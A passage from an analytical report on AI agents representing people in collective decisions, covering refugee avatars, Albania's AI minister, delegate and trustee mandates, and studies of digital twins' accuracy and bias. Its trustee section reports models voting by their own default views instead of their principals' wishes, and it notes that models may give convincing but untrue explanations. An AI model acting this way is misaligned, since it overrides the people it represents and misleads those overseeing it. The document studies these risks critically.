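According to SCTY's *Ask Amina* (2025), Grainne O'Hara, a former director of international protection at the UN refugee agency, asked at the workshop why anyone would build a synthetic refugee when real ones can speak for themselves. Daniel Naujoks, who teaches international affairs at Columbia University, said that "having one voice stand in for millions is not participation". Another participant wondered whether avatars built on aid agencies' own reports would only repeat the agencies' views back to them.

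Albrecht defends the avatars mainly by comparing them with the alternatives. During a war or an epidemic, aid workers may have no survey data, and Amina's answers could be better than nothing. Ordinary surveys also have faults, since interpreters often lack training and refugees may shape their answers to suit someone who controls their supplies. This is a reasonable case for using Amina as one source of information among others. But the researchers could check Amina's answers only because somebody had already surveyed real refugees. If aid workers used the avatar where nobody can run a survey, which is where it would be most useful, they would have no way to check its answers.

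Albrecht wants refugee-led organisations from Darfur to review and approve avatars like Amina, and to have real power over their development. *The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action* (Albrecht, 2025) adds that communities should be able to reject how an avatar portrays them. This would be a large improvement, but it leaves open who authorised the organisations. Someone at the workshop asked, "Who gets to approve Amina's voice?", and what would happen if the community disagreed. Liselott Hitz, who led research on the avatars, answered the criticism by saying they were a quick demonstration meant to raise such questions before someone deployed a real product.

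Abdalla raises less of a problem, at least in its intended use. Negotiators would practise on it before meeting real commanders, and nobody would treat its concessions as promises by the Rapid Support Forces. For that purpose it needs to be realistic, but it doesn't need the group's permission.

### Albania's AI minister

Diella, Albania's AI "minister", has a formal appointment, which Amina lacks. Albania's information-society agency first built it as a chatbot, using technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, and the government later gave it ministerial rank (Pérez, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta*, 2026). Its job, from September 2025, was to fight corruption in public procurement. A year later, Prime Minister Edi Rama told the UN General Assembly that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable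 (Zëri, *Rama*, 2026).

An elected government chose Diella, so its authority can at least be traced back to the voters. Accountability is much harder to establish, because Diella has no salary or reputation to lose, as a human minister who mishandles a contract can. Any sanction has to fall on the people who appointed or run it. Hasanaliaj (2026), in *Albania's AI Turn*, asks who is in charge when algorithms shape the state's decisions.

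By Diella's first anniversary, the agency that developed it was under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders, as ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports. The allegation concerns the agency and doesn't show that Diella steered a contract to anyone. But when a government gives software a minister's rank, some of the power goes to whoever builds and maintains it. The investigation also makes it hard for Diella to serve as the symbol of clean government it was supposed to be.

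### Speaking for a viewpoint

A more modest description of avatars like Amina is that they represent discourses instead of people. John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer proposed in 2008 that some bodies should do this. A discourse, in their sense, is a shared way of understanding an issue, with its own concepts, assumptions and judgements. They had in mind organisations such as the World Trade Organization, whose decisions affect too many people for everyone to take part and whose officials are unelected.

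On the estate, the street might be a route for customers and deliveries in one discourse, and a place where children play in another. The same shopkeeper could hold both views, as a business owner and as a parent. An agent could argue for the play street without claiming that any household had authorised it. This approach suits the agents in the first section that represent viewpoints, such as the one that speaks for passing cyclists. It would also suit Amina better than claiming to be a typical refugee, provided that several avatars expressed refugees' different views.

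A discourse can't appoint or dismiss an agent, so somebody else has to decide which discourses deserve one. There is also no obvious way to count discourses. If the play street has one agent and the delivery route has three, a vote among the agents would give the delivery route three times the votes just because a developer thought of three versions of it. Agents of this kind should therefore be able to speak but not vote, and their prompts should be public.

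### Minorities, and people who cannot appoint anyone

An agent properly authorised by its group can still fail to represent some members. The philosopher Iris Marion Young gave the example of a Latino representative who speaks for straight Latinos at the expense of gay and lesbian ones. Even a good representative can't express everything about many people, so Young thought representation should preserve the differences among them instead of giving them one common identity.

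All 40 tenants rank the plans the same way, but their reasons may differ. Suppose 34 want plan A because it keeps out traffic, and six want it because it includes level crossings for wheelchairs. An agent that summarises their reasons as "less traffic" still has the ranking right. But if the owners' agent offers to support plan A without the crossings, the tenants' agent may accept and give away the only thing six of its principals wanted. Human representatives make this mistake too, but an AI agent can avoid it more easily. It can interview everyone, so it could record each reason and how many people gave it, and ask the six before accepting.

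The political scientist Jane Mansbridge thinks disadvantaged groups benefit most from being represented by their own members in certain conditions, such as when they distrust outsiders or haven't yet worked out what their interests are. Both conditions are reasons for caution about AI agents, which are outsiders to every human group. For example, a tenant who distrusts the landlord is unlikely to confide in an agent that the landlord pays for.

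Salkin, however, lists situations where an outsider may be the better choice. Speaking in person may be too great a burden, the audience may be prejudiced against members of the group, or a member who speaks up may risk serious harm. A tenant whose landlord punishes complaints might prefer an agent that can pass on the complaint anonymously. This is one of the better arguments for AI representatives, and it is compatible with requiring authorisation, because the tenant can still choose the agent.

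Young children, people with severe dementia and people not yet born can't choose an agent, but Schneier and Sanders would give some of them AI proxies. A parent or guardian can appoint an agent for a child, as they already appoint lawyers, and can object when it goes wrong. For people not yet born, only a public body acting under a law can do this, and today's voters decide the content of that law. Such an agent may still be useful if it points out harms that others ignore, but its authority comes from the living, and it should say so. Refugees in Metche can give or refuse permission, so the fact that others can't is no reason not to ask them.

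### If the AI would govern better

The argument so far has assumed that authorisation is worth having even when an agent would do well without it. Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* tests this assumption with an imaginary ruler called the "algocrat". It has read everything in digital form and knows what citizens want, but it follows its own judgement about justice and the common good. The question is whether authorisation would still be worth having if the algocrat governed better than any parliament.

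People who value democracy only for its results would then have to give it up. Lechterman thinks they would even have a moral duty to hand over power. Others value democracy because it treats citizens as equals, but Lechterman doubts that they can resist algocracy either. A dictator is one person placed above the rest, whereas the algocrat isn't a member of society and doesn't demand privileges. The remaining argument is that people would be alienated because they could not see the laws, even good ones, as their own work. Lechterman takes this seriously but isn't sure how much weight it deserves, since many people might accept some alienation in return for much less injustice. In a 2021 survey that Lechterman cites, 51% of Europeans and over 75% of Chinese respondents supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, compared with 40% of Americans and 31% of Britons.

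The argument about equality has a better reply than Lechterman allows. Even if the algocrat stands outside society, the people who train it, own its computers and decide when to update it belong to society, and they would have far more power than their fellow citizens. Diella's developers are a small example. Lechterman can stipulate that nobody controls the algocrat, but a government that bought one from a supplier could not know this was true.

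Slater's example is closer to an AI representative. An AI called Landru designs policies from data about the whole population. Its proposals are so good that politicians start copying them, and eventually the citizens vote to follow Landru automatically. Slater grants that its laws are excellent and match what people would want if well informed, but argues that the society has still lost its self-government. A self-governing group has to make its important decisions itself, just as a person who lets someone else choose their career and home isn't leading their own life.

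It isn't clear that groups are enough like people for this argument to work. Slater assumes they are, but acknowledges the debate. A person who chooses a career is the author of that choice, but an owner who votes against plan A and loses is not the author of the group's decision. To this owner, a decision by the other households may feel no more like self-government than a decision by Landru. The difference is that the owner had a say in the households' decision and might have won, but this shows fair treatment more than authorship.

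A second difficulty is that people already hand over most decisions. Voters choose a parliament, which then passes hundreds of laws they never hear of, and Slater counts this as authorisation. A regular, well-informed vote on whether to keep Landru ought to count as well. Slater accepts that it might, if the votes came often enough, but doesn't say how often. The argument therefore rules out a permanent handover, but not an AI representative with a limited term.

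Slater's remedy is for the public to vote on what an AI proposes, after seeing why it prefers that proposal to the alternatives. Not everyone has to follow the explanation, as long as some people can follow it and explain it to the rest. The hard part is making sure the explanation is true, because a language model can write a convincing reason for almost any decision, including one it reached in some other way.

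### Delegates and trustees

Once an agent has authority, it needs a mandate that sets out what it should seek, what it may concede and what it must not concede. People have long argued over how closely a representative has to follow instructions. A delegate follows the stated wishes of the people it represents, and a trustee uses its own judgement of their interests.

Edmund Burke made the classic case for trustees in a speech to the voters of Bristol in 1774. He argued that a representative owes voters his judgement and fails them if he gives it up whenever they disagree. He described Parliament as the assembly of one nation, seeking the good of the whole, rather than "a congress of ambassadors" for rival interests. Burke withdrew from Bristol's next election, in 1780, when he seemed sure to lose. James Madison, whom theorists associate with the delegate side, warned that "enlightened statesmen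 will not always be at the helm" and thought that responding to the varied preferences of a large population gave some protection against bad leaders.

Pitkin thought both sides were right, because representing people means acting for them, which takes more than repeating their instructions but doesn't allow ignoring them. Rehfeld argues that the old debate mixes up three separate questions: whether the representative aims at the good of everyone or only of its own group, whose judgement it relies on, and how far it responds to the threat of punishment. A designer can set these separately. The shopkeepers' agent might pursue only the shopkeepers' good, use its own judgement about parking, and be open to dismissal at any time. Burke would have approved of the agent using its own judgement, but not of it pursuing only the shopkeepers' good.

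Bargaining soon raises questions that a pure delegate's instructions don't cover. Suppose the owners' agent offers a version of plan C that closes the street to cars in the evening. The shopkeepers said nothing about evenings. Their agent can ask all 25, which is slow but safe, or work out what they would want. Any mandate for bargaining therefore needs to specify what the agent does when its instructions run out, and what counts as an instruction. Lechterman discusses a proposal to learn what citizens want from their travel, shopping and browsing, and objects that impulse buying and doom-scrolling may show people's vices better than their values. An agent that treated such behaviour as instructions would look like a delegate but rely heavily on its own interpretation.

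A group with a human representative can also reduce the problem by choosing someone who already wants what its members want, so that they need to watch and punish that person less. Mansbridge calls this the "selection model". The shopkeepers, for example, could send another shopkeeper. To do the same with an AI agent, they would need to know which way it leans when it uses its own judgement.

### What happens when the model decides what is good for you

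Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested this on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. They used GPT-4o to write short biographies of 100 varied, fictional American voters. Each model then voted yes or no on behalf of these voters on contested proposals, such as raising the minimum wage or increasing immigration, and on five topics where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and the safety of genetically modified food. They also wrote an opposite version of each proposal and asked each model for its own view with no voter in mind, which they call its default.

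As a delegate, the model simply predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how good a yes and a no would be for that person. In one version it gave each option a score from 0 to 100 for each of the next six five-year periods. The researchers then added up the scores, giving less weight to later periods:

U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

Here u₀ is the score for the first five years, u₁ for the next five, and so on. The number α lies between 0 and 1, and a higher α gives the future more weight. The trustee votes for the option with the higher total. In a second version, the model gave each option a short-term and a long-term score, and the researchers varied the relative weight of the two.

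Suppose a shopkeeper's agent has to vote on closing the street to cars. It expects the closure to hurt trade at first and help later, so it scores a yes vote at 40, 50, 60, 70, 70 and 70 over six periods, and a no vote at 55 throughout. The discount factor α sets how much later periods count. No wins by about 108 to 95 if α is 0.5, but yes wins by 360 to 330 if α is 1. Whoever chooses α therefore decides how the agent votes, even though the shopkeeper's opinion and the forecasts are the same in both cases.

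On contested issues, giving more weight to the long term moved the votes towards the model's own default:

| Model | Delegate votes matching the default | Long-term trustee votes matching the default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. The defaults on contested issues leaned liberal, so the shift affected some voters much more than others. Agreement with the default rose from 19% to nearly 62% among Republican profiles and fell from 92% to 86% among Democrats. Agreement rose from 54% to 76% for people earning under $50,000, but only from 73% to 78% for those earning over $100,000. Among the exceptions, Claude Sonnet agreed less with its own default on the minimum wage when it acted as a trustee.

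Trustees also moved closer to the experts on most of the topics where experts agree. Support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. GPT-4o mini was an exception, partly because its answers on tariffs and modified food changed with the wording.

Fulay and colleagues present this as a trade-off in which trustees make better-informed decisions on settled questions and more biased ones on contested questions. But every model's default already matched the expert view on all five settled topics, so the trustees may have been moving towards the model's default in both cases. Determining whether a trustee uses knowledge or only its own opinions would require testing it on questions where the model's default is wrong.

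The voters were also imaginary, so nobody could ask them how they would have voted or whether they welcomed the trustee's judgement. Some of the shift could be good advice, since a low-income voter's long-term interests may well differ from that voter's opinions, but the experiment can't separate good advice from bias. The four models are now old, but that isn't very reassuring, because each company's larger model shifted more than its smaller one.

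For the estate, the sensible default is a delegate with limited discretion. The choice between a quiet street and a busy one is mostly about what people value, and the trustees' drift is hardest to defend on questions of that kind. An agent that thinks its shopkeeper is making a mistake can explain why before the vote and let the shopkeeper decide. It can use its own judgement on details, within limits the shopkeeper sets. Agents for small children have to be trustees, since the children have few stated wishes to follow. This experiment is more worrying in their case, because the model's leanings would decide most of what those wishes leave open and no principal would be able to notice.

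### Shareholders already have proxies

*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes shareholder voting as a test for AI representatives because company law already lets shareholders appoint someone else to vote for them. Many small investors own shares through mutual funds, whose managers cast the votes with little idea of what those investors want. Since 2021, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have introduced schemes that let investors choose among ready-made voting policies, such as one that favours environmental proposals or follows religious guidelines. Only 2% of eligible investors joined Vanguard's pilot. Another proposal is to have about 150 randomly chosen investors discuss the trade-offs and write guidelines for the manager, but this would leave out nearly all investors.

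Under the new proposal, each investor would answer questions about their values, and a language model would estimate how likely they would be to support each motion. The fund would weight these estimates by the money each person had invested and add them up. It could then split its votes in the same proportion or cast them all with the majority. Investors would receive a notice of each vote with the reasons for it, and could correct their agent for next time.

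Several questions about authority are already settled in this setting. A register shows who the members are, each motion has a fixed text, and an investor can withdraw. The setting is a poor model for the estate in one respect, because an investor with ten times the money gets ten times the votes. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that it's unclear who would be legally responsible if an AI misrepresented an investor, since financial rules assume that humans make the decisions.

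They describe the agents as delegates, but they also hope the agents will eventually predict how investors would vote with much more time and knowledge. That is a trustee's job, and their other experiment shows how a model's own opinions can influence those predictions. An investor who authorised an agent to copy their views would need to authorise this change separately.

Low participation may also persist with AI agents. If investors have to sign up for an agent, perhaps no more than 2% will. A fund could instead give everyone an agent automatically. Participation would then look high, but agents would cast most of the votes on behalf of investors who never gave an instruction. An investor's silence about a default is weak authorisation, though arguably no weaker than what fund managers rely on now. A fund could leave silent investors' shares out of the count, or report their votes separately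 so that nobody mistakes them for instructions.

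## How an agent learns what its people want, and how accurately

When a proposal isn't covered by the mandate, such as closing the street on market days, an agent has to use what it has learned so far to predict what its principal would say. It may have asked about the wrong things or kept the wrong details, and its language model fills any gap with a plausible guess.

### From an interview to an opinion

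An agent usually starts with a survey, an interview or both. Everyone answers the same questions in a survey, so the answers are easy to compare, but a survey can't reveal a concern that its designers didn't think of. An interviewer can follow up on an unexpected answer. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The same people filled in surveys, and a language model then used the interviews, the surveys or both to predict their answers to other questions. In the current version of the study, which uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, interviews worked better for questions about work, religion and well-being, surveys worked better for questions about attitudes, and using both worked best.

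Even after two hours of talk, the transcripts contained explicit answers to only about one in ten of the test questions, and gave the model some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For the rest, the model presumably relied on what similar people tend to think.

The agent then has to store what it heard, often as a summary. Summarizing seems to reduce accuracy only slightly on average. The model got 69.4% of answers right with full interviews and 68.7% with bullet-point summaries. Even after the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, it got 67.1%. But these scores are averages over 150 questions, so a summary that left out the one sentence that matters most to a person, such as a shopkeeper's mention of a loading bay, would score almost as well as one that kept it.

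Next, a developer can put the stored material in the prompt, which is the text the model reads before it answers, or fine-tune the model by training it further on examples. A household can read and correct a prompt but not a fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning can be more accurate, though. In Park and colleagues' study, it raised a smaller open model's accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2%, but the training required other people's answers to the test questions, and an estate facing a new proposal wouldn't have such answers.

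Finally, the model writes an opinion or casts a vote, which can reflect its default response to the topic more than what the person told it.

### A Stanford class trains its agents

*Training AI to Govern for Us* (2026) describes an exercise with thirty Stanford undergraduates. Before class, the students voted yes or no on ten real shareholder proposals, without knowing that their votes would later be used to test AI agents. In class, each student discussed with Claude how they would vote and why. The system pasted each student's answers into the prompt of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, which then voted on the same ten proposals. On average, the agents agreed with their students 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

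Two agents matched their students on all ten votes. After about twenty questions, one student noticed that Claude kept returning to subjects she had already covered, so she asked it for ten quick questions that it thought she would find hard. The other student answered only a few questions but told Claude to challenge his answers, which turned the interview into a debate.

If all thirty agents had tossed coins, the chance of two or more perfect scores would have been about 1 in 2,500. If each agent had a 62% chance of predicting any given vote correctly, the chance would have been about 3%, and higher if some students were easier to predict than others. So the two perfect scores are weak evidence for either interviewing method, especially as the methods were nearly opposites. Coin tossing is also a weak baseline. In Park and colleagues' sample, random guessing got 35% of answers right, while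 always picking the most common answer got 59.3%. An agent that ignored its student and voted with most of the class might have done nearly as well as the real agents.

Other students tried to teach Claude how they reason. One answered just five questions, but explained the rule behind each answer, its exceptions and the subjects where it shouldn't apply. Another asked Claude what it had assumed about him, and it named a general preference for transparency that he recognised but had never put into words. Asking this takes little effort and exposes a bad inference before the agent votes on it. The interview should also record how strongly the person feels about each issue, because few of the agents had this information when they later bargained in a mock legislature.

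The harder problem was that students often didn't know what they thought. Sometimes Claude helped them find out, and sometimes they felt it was doing the thinking for them. An agent can't faithfully represent a view its principal hasn't formed yet. On the estate, hardly anyone will have a settled opinion about market days, so an honest agent would ask or abstain.

### Opinions written from memory

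On Habermolt, the public platform where agents deliberate for absent users, an agent interviews its user and keeps notes in a free-text memory that it uses in every discussion. The user sets how often the agent looks for new discussions. It joins the ones it judges it has enough information about, writes a short opinion in the user's name, and ranks the statements that other agents have proposed. Users can also send their agent to a particular discussion after it interviews them about the topic.

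Low and colleagues wanted to know whether an agent working only from memory represents its user as well as one that has just interviewed its user on the topic. They couldn't observe this directly, so they measured how similar the opinions within each discussion were, using cosine similarity, which compares numerical summaries of two texts and is closer to 1 the more alike they are. Opinions written from memory had an average similarity of 0.745, while those written after a topic interview were more varied, with an average of 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory opened with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is", even though nearly all those agents had substantial notes on their users.

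The most likely explanation is that the opinions reflected the model's own view of the topic. Agents that users ran on their own systems, probably with a wider range of models, produced opinions that were just as similar (0.747). Longer notes didn't help either, since users who had them had opinions slightly more like everyone else's.

The evidence is weak, though, because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, compared with 766 from memory, and people who agree to an interview may already hold more distinctive views. Similar opinions can also be accurate, since users may really agree. Still, a topic interview takes a few minutes, so an estate with one street to plan has no good reason to skip it.

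### Leading the vote to the same outcome

*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agent represents someone faithfully if the group's decision mechanism produces the same result as it would have if that person had taken part. The mechanism is whatever turns people's statements or votes into a result.

Let ω be the outcome when people speak for themselves, and ω′ the outcome when agents replace some or all of them. Q lists how much each participant values an outcome, and L measures the distance between two such lists. The agents' error is then

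D = max L(E[Q(ω)], E[Q(ω′)])

E is the average over the ways the discussion could go, and the maximum is the worst case among the mechanisms and valuations the designer wants to cover. The agents are perfect representatives if D is zero.

This is a weaker requirement than copying everything the person would say. A perfect copy always passes, but so does an agent that differs from the person only in ways that don't affect the result. Jarrett and colleagues prove that if the mechanism ignores some feature of people's statements, such as their style, some acceptable representatives aren't copies. On the estate, suppose the agents of six tenants report the ranking A, C, B instead of A, B, C. If the households count only first choices, the mistake doesn't change the result. If they award points, it makes plan A win instead of plan B. Whether the agents are faithful therefore depends on the rule,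 which is another reason to choose the rule first.

A small error in the first round of a discussion can change what everyone says in the second, so getting each statement nearly right is not enough for an agent either.

The outcome standard can miss an agent's mistakes when its owner has little influence. If the households count first choices, plan A leads by 40 to 35, and no single household can change the winner. An agent could then vote against its owner's wishes and still have an error of zero. Covering more mechanisms helps only if some of them let that household's vote affect the result. A household may also object to what an agent says in its name, even if the statement doesn't affect the result. The standard is therefore more useful to a designer testing a whole system than to a person deciding whether to trust an agent.

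To see whether models can meet the standard, Jarrett and colleagues used data from British participants who had worked with an AI mediator. In groups of three to five, people wrote opinions on a political question, the mediator drafted a joint statement, each person criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers fine-tuned two language models to write the criticisms. The models read the draft, the person's opinion on the question, and what that person had written about other questions. Training rewarded them for assigning a high probability to the criticism the person wrote, so it taught them to copy people rather than directly to meet the outcome standard.

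The researchers then tested the models on people and questions that weren't in the training data. The mediator's final statements suited participants clearly worse when untrained models replaced them, but there was little or no loss with fine-tuned models. The 30-billion-parameter model represented people's concerns better than the 1-billion-parameter model. For example, one participant supported a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger model's response included that worry, while the smaller model's response only agreed with the draft. Models given only a person's demographics did much worse than models given the person's other answers.

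These results cover only part of an agent's job. The model always had the person's own opinion on the question, which an agent working from memory wouldn't have. A second model, not the participants themselves, judged how well each final statement suited them. When the researchers replaced only one person, the statement changed little whichever model they used, perhaps because the mediator tended to ignore unusual criticisms. As with the powerless household, a bad agent does the least measurable harm to people the system already ignores.

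### Digital twins and the people they copy

An agent that acts for an absent person needs to predict answers the person hasn't given. Much of the evidence on how well models do this comes from tests of digital twins, which are models of one particular person, like those Hidalgo proposed.

In an early test on Brazilian voters, now mostly of historical interest, Gudiño and colleagues fine-tuned six models, including Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, which reprints the study, reports that the models predicted people's choices better than a rule that assumed everyone supports whatever the candidate on their own political side proposes. Adding the models' predictions to a random sample of voters also gave a better estimate of what the whole group wanted than the sample alone.

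Newer studies compare the twin with the person's own consistency, because people don't always give the same answer twice. Park and colleagues' participants repeated the questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, after two weeks, and 79.5% of their answers stayed the same. Many researchers therefore divide a twin's accuracy by the person's own, a method that *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains. Applied to Park and colleagues' averages, it gives the last column here:

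| Basis for the prediction | Answers right | Divided by people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Surveys | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% |
| Interview and surveys, fine-tuned | 75.2% | 95% |
| The same person's earlier answers | 79.5% | 100% |

The last column can be misleading on its own. Guessing the most common answer, without knowing anything about the person, already scores 75%, so a twin that scores 87% is only 12 points better. The same caution applies to Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of about 2,000 people who each answered over 500 questions. Its twins reached about 88% of people's own consistency, according to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), but reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects tested.

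Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave those twins a much harder test. They invited the original participants back for 19 new studies, on subjects from politics to luxury shopping, and compared them with their twins on 164 outcomes. They scored each answer by how close it was to the person's own. On a scale from 1 to 7, for example, answering 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748. A model given only demographics averaged 0.746, and a model given no information about the person averaged 0.734. Random answers averaged 0.629.

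The twins were somewhat better at ranking people by their answers. The correlation between twins' and people's answers averaged about 0.20, compared with 0.145 for demographics alone, where 1 would mean the answers rose and fell together exactly. A twin might therefore help identify which owners are most likely to accept a compromise but be wrong about whether any of them would. Correlations were lower on political questions, which are the ones an AI representative would face.

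The two studies reach different conclusions about how much personal data helps, probably in good part because they used different test questions. Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped with the interviews and surveys, but they were still predicting social attitudes from long accounts of people's lives and attitudes. Peng and colleagues asked about things that the original 500 questions barely covered. Park and colleagues also used a newer model, but better models may not close the gap. Peng and colleagues tried several others, including Gemini 3 Pro, without much improvement. They also trained a conventional statistical model on up to 650 people's answers to each new question, and its correlation stayed below 0.29. The 500 answers may therefore contain little information about how someone will respond to something new.

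For the estate, this means an agent should do reasonably well on questions close to the interview, such as a variant of plan A with wider pavements. It will do worse on deals nobody had imagined, which bargaining tends to produce.

Twins also predict decisions about money poorly. Park and colleagues had people play five economic games for real stakes, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. Twins built from interviews and surveys predicted their choices no better than assuming that everyone behaves like the average person, partly because the models acted more like the self-interested, calculating people in economics textbooks. An agent may therefore not know that a shopkeeper would accept a smaller payment to keep the peace with the neighbours.

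Twins that learn from what people leave online, as Hidalgo suggested, look even less promising. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave models people's Facebook posts and had them fill in a personality questionnaire as each person would. The posts didn't consistently improve the answers, and the models did best with people who scored near the middle of each trait. The models were fairly old, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, but pulling unusual people towards the average is a serious flaw in a representative, however old the model.

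### Why a principal's approval isn't enough

One safeguard is to show people their agent and ask whether it represents them. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which designs tests for representative agents, proposes a stricter version called the "Volitional Turing Test". An agent passes if people can't distinguish its choices from those they would have made themselves.

*Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026) suggests that people are poor judges of how accurately an agent represents them. Twelve British participants helped build agents that would state their preferences about home energy. They corrected a written description of themselves, compared the agent's answers with their own, and revised the description until the answers improved. Ten of the twelve strongly agreed that the agent represented them well. But when participants and their agents responded separately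 to new scenarios, agreement ranged from nearly complete to almost none.

The agents were also wrong in consistent ways. None of them chose a neutral answer, though some people did, and the agents were much more likely than people to express strong support or opposition. When a scenario involved charging electric cars more slowly at times of low renewable power, the agent was in favour and the person against in every clear disagreement between them. People could not have noticed this pattern by looking only at their own agent.

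Fell thinks that the process produced some of the trust. People saw the agent improve, felt some ownership of it, and sometimes liked its answer so much that they adopted it. One participant's agent mentioned hardships they hadn't raised, and they welcomed this as a clever account of their own view. A study of twelve people can't show how common these effects are, but it would be easy to fix the order by having people answer before they see the agent's answer.

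### Flattened and caricatured groups

An agent that speaks for a whole group, or that relies on demographics when its notes are insufficient, can make two opposite errors. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026) distinguishes flattening, which suppresses variety within and between groups, from caricature, which exaggerates stereotypical differences. Researchers have recently found strong evidence of both.

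*Necessary for What?* (2026) compared simulated answers with two real surveys. The simulated difference between two groups was typically about a fifth of the real one. For example, Black Americans were 20 percentage points less likely than White Americans to say that reducing economic inequality shouldn't be a federal priority, but in seven of the eleven models the two groups were within 5 points of each other. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports that replacing a person's entire demographic identity in the prompt changed the model's answers by less than 2% of their error.

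*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found the opposite. Simulated conservatives and liberals held the opinions expected of them far more reliably than real ones do. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real Americans, but explained 60% to 69% in the models. For confidence in banks, the real figure was about 1.5% and the highest model figure was about 67%.

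These findings are compatible, because the models seem to overuse some labels and underuse others. In *Necessary for What?*, the same models missed a difference by race, reversed one by religion and overstated one by income. *SimBench* (2025) found that models lost the most accuracy when they simulated groups defined by how religious people are, and lost little for groups defined by gender or age. A designer therefore can't correct the problem by scaling every difference equally.

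Rich personal data does help. Park and colleagues measured eight known distortions, such as answers that vary too little and attitudes that follow ideology too closely. Using interviews and surveys together, instead of demographics alone, cut seven of them by about half. The exception was overly rational play in economic games. But simulated attitudes still followed ideology more closely than real ones did, with an average correlation of 0.38 instead of 0.26. On the estate, a similar error would make the three groups look more divided than they are, and their agents might never look for a deal that some tenants and some owners would accept.

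### How a good average hides a minority

Suppose the estate votes on closing the street to cars in the evening, and the agents predict each household's vote:

| | Households | Really in favour | In favour according to agents | Agents wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopkeepers | 25 | 5 | 13 | 8 |
| Tenants and owners | 75 | 50 | 44 | 6 |
| Whole estate | 100 | 55 | 57 | 14 |

The agents are right about 86% of households, and their estimate of total support is only 2 points too high. But they report that 52% of shopkeepers support the closure, when only 20% do. Eight agents wrongly reported shopkeepers as supporters and six wrongly reported tenants and owners as opponents, so the errors nearly cancelled out in the total. The closure passes either way, but the other agents would have no reason to offer the shopkeepers anything in return, because most shopkeepers seem to want it.

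Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, found much the same pattern in real data. They asked models to predict American survey respondents' votes in three presidential elections from short profiles of each person. For 2020, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right about 85% of individuals, and its overall total was only 3.1 points off. But it overstated support for the Democratic candidate by 13.5 points among Native American voters. The sample included only 89 of them, so the exact size of the error is uncertain. Errors for larger groups were more consistent. In all three elections, Claude understated Democratic support among men by 8 to 11 points, and it made the gap between men and women about three times too wide.

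Running the model several times and taking the majority answer didn't help, because Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for over 99% of voters. An instruction not to under-represent the voter's racial or ethnic community made the results worse, and roughly doubled the error for Native American voters, from 12.4 to 25.8 points. The model apparently relied on the instruction's assumption that people in the same community vote alike.

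Changing what the model knew about each voter worked better. Removing gender from the profiles cut Claude's largest error for a gender group by 42%, and removing education cut its largest error for an education group by 64%. But removing race raised the average error across racial groups by about 42%. These results don't give a general rule about which facts an agent should have, so designers need to test each one. These agents had only a few lines about each voter, and agents that had interviewed people would probably do better. With any agent, though, a small group contributes too little to the average accuracy to pull it down.

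### Testing an agent before it votes

A fidelity test has to begin before the interviews, when each household on the estate could answer, say, 20 questions about the street. The organisers would keep those answers from the agents. These held-out questions should include the kinds of deal that might come up in bargaining, because an agent can get plans A, B and C right just by repeating what it heard. After the interviews, the agents would answer the same questions.

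The agents' score should be compared with simpler methods, such as always giving the estate's most common answer, or using an agent that knows only whether the household rents, owns or runs a shop. If the interviews don't make the agents more accurate than either of these, the agents represent only types of household, and the estate may as well describe them that way.

Two weeks later, the households answer the questions again without seeing their first answers. An agent that matches a household's answers 75% of the time is about as good as anyone could hope for if the household matches its own earlier answers 80% of the time, but poor if the household matches them 95% of the time. The second round also identifies questions on which people keep changing their minds, and the agent should ask its household about those before it votes.

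The organisers should then break the errors down by group and record both the size and direction of each error. An agent that is wrong about shopkeepers equally often in both directions distorts the group's total much less than one that always overstates their support for the closure. Groups may also differ in how consistent their members are. In Park and colleagues' study, the best twins were 5.2 points more accurate for some ideological groups than for others, but people's own consistency also varied by 5.2 points, so the gap in accuracy wasn't clear evidence of bias.

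A very small group, such as six tenants who need level crossings, can't provide a reliable error rate, and it is easier to show each of them what their agent plans to say. The estate can also apply Jarrett and colleagues' standard by running its voting rule once on the households' real answers and once on the agents' answers, then checking whether the same plan wins.

Even after an agent passes, CIP wants continued testing for gaps as the agent takes on new topics. The agent should also be retested when its language model changes. Park and colleagues found that the older GPT-4o distorted people's answers differently from Claude Opus 5.5, even though both had the same information about the same people.

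## Turning many positions into one decision

Even if all 100 agents report their households' rankings perfectly, the rankings don't settle which street plan to choose, because three reasonable ways of counting them select three different plans.

### Three rules and three winners

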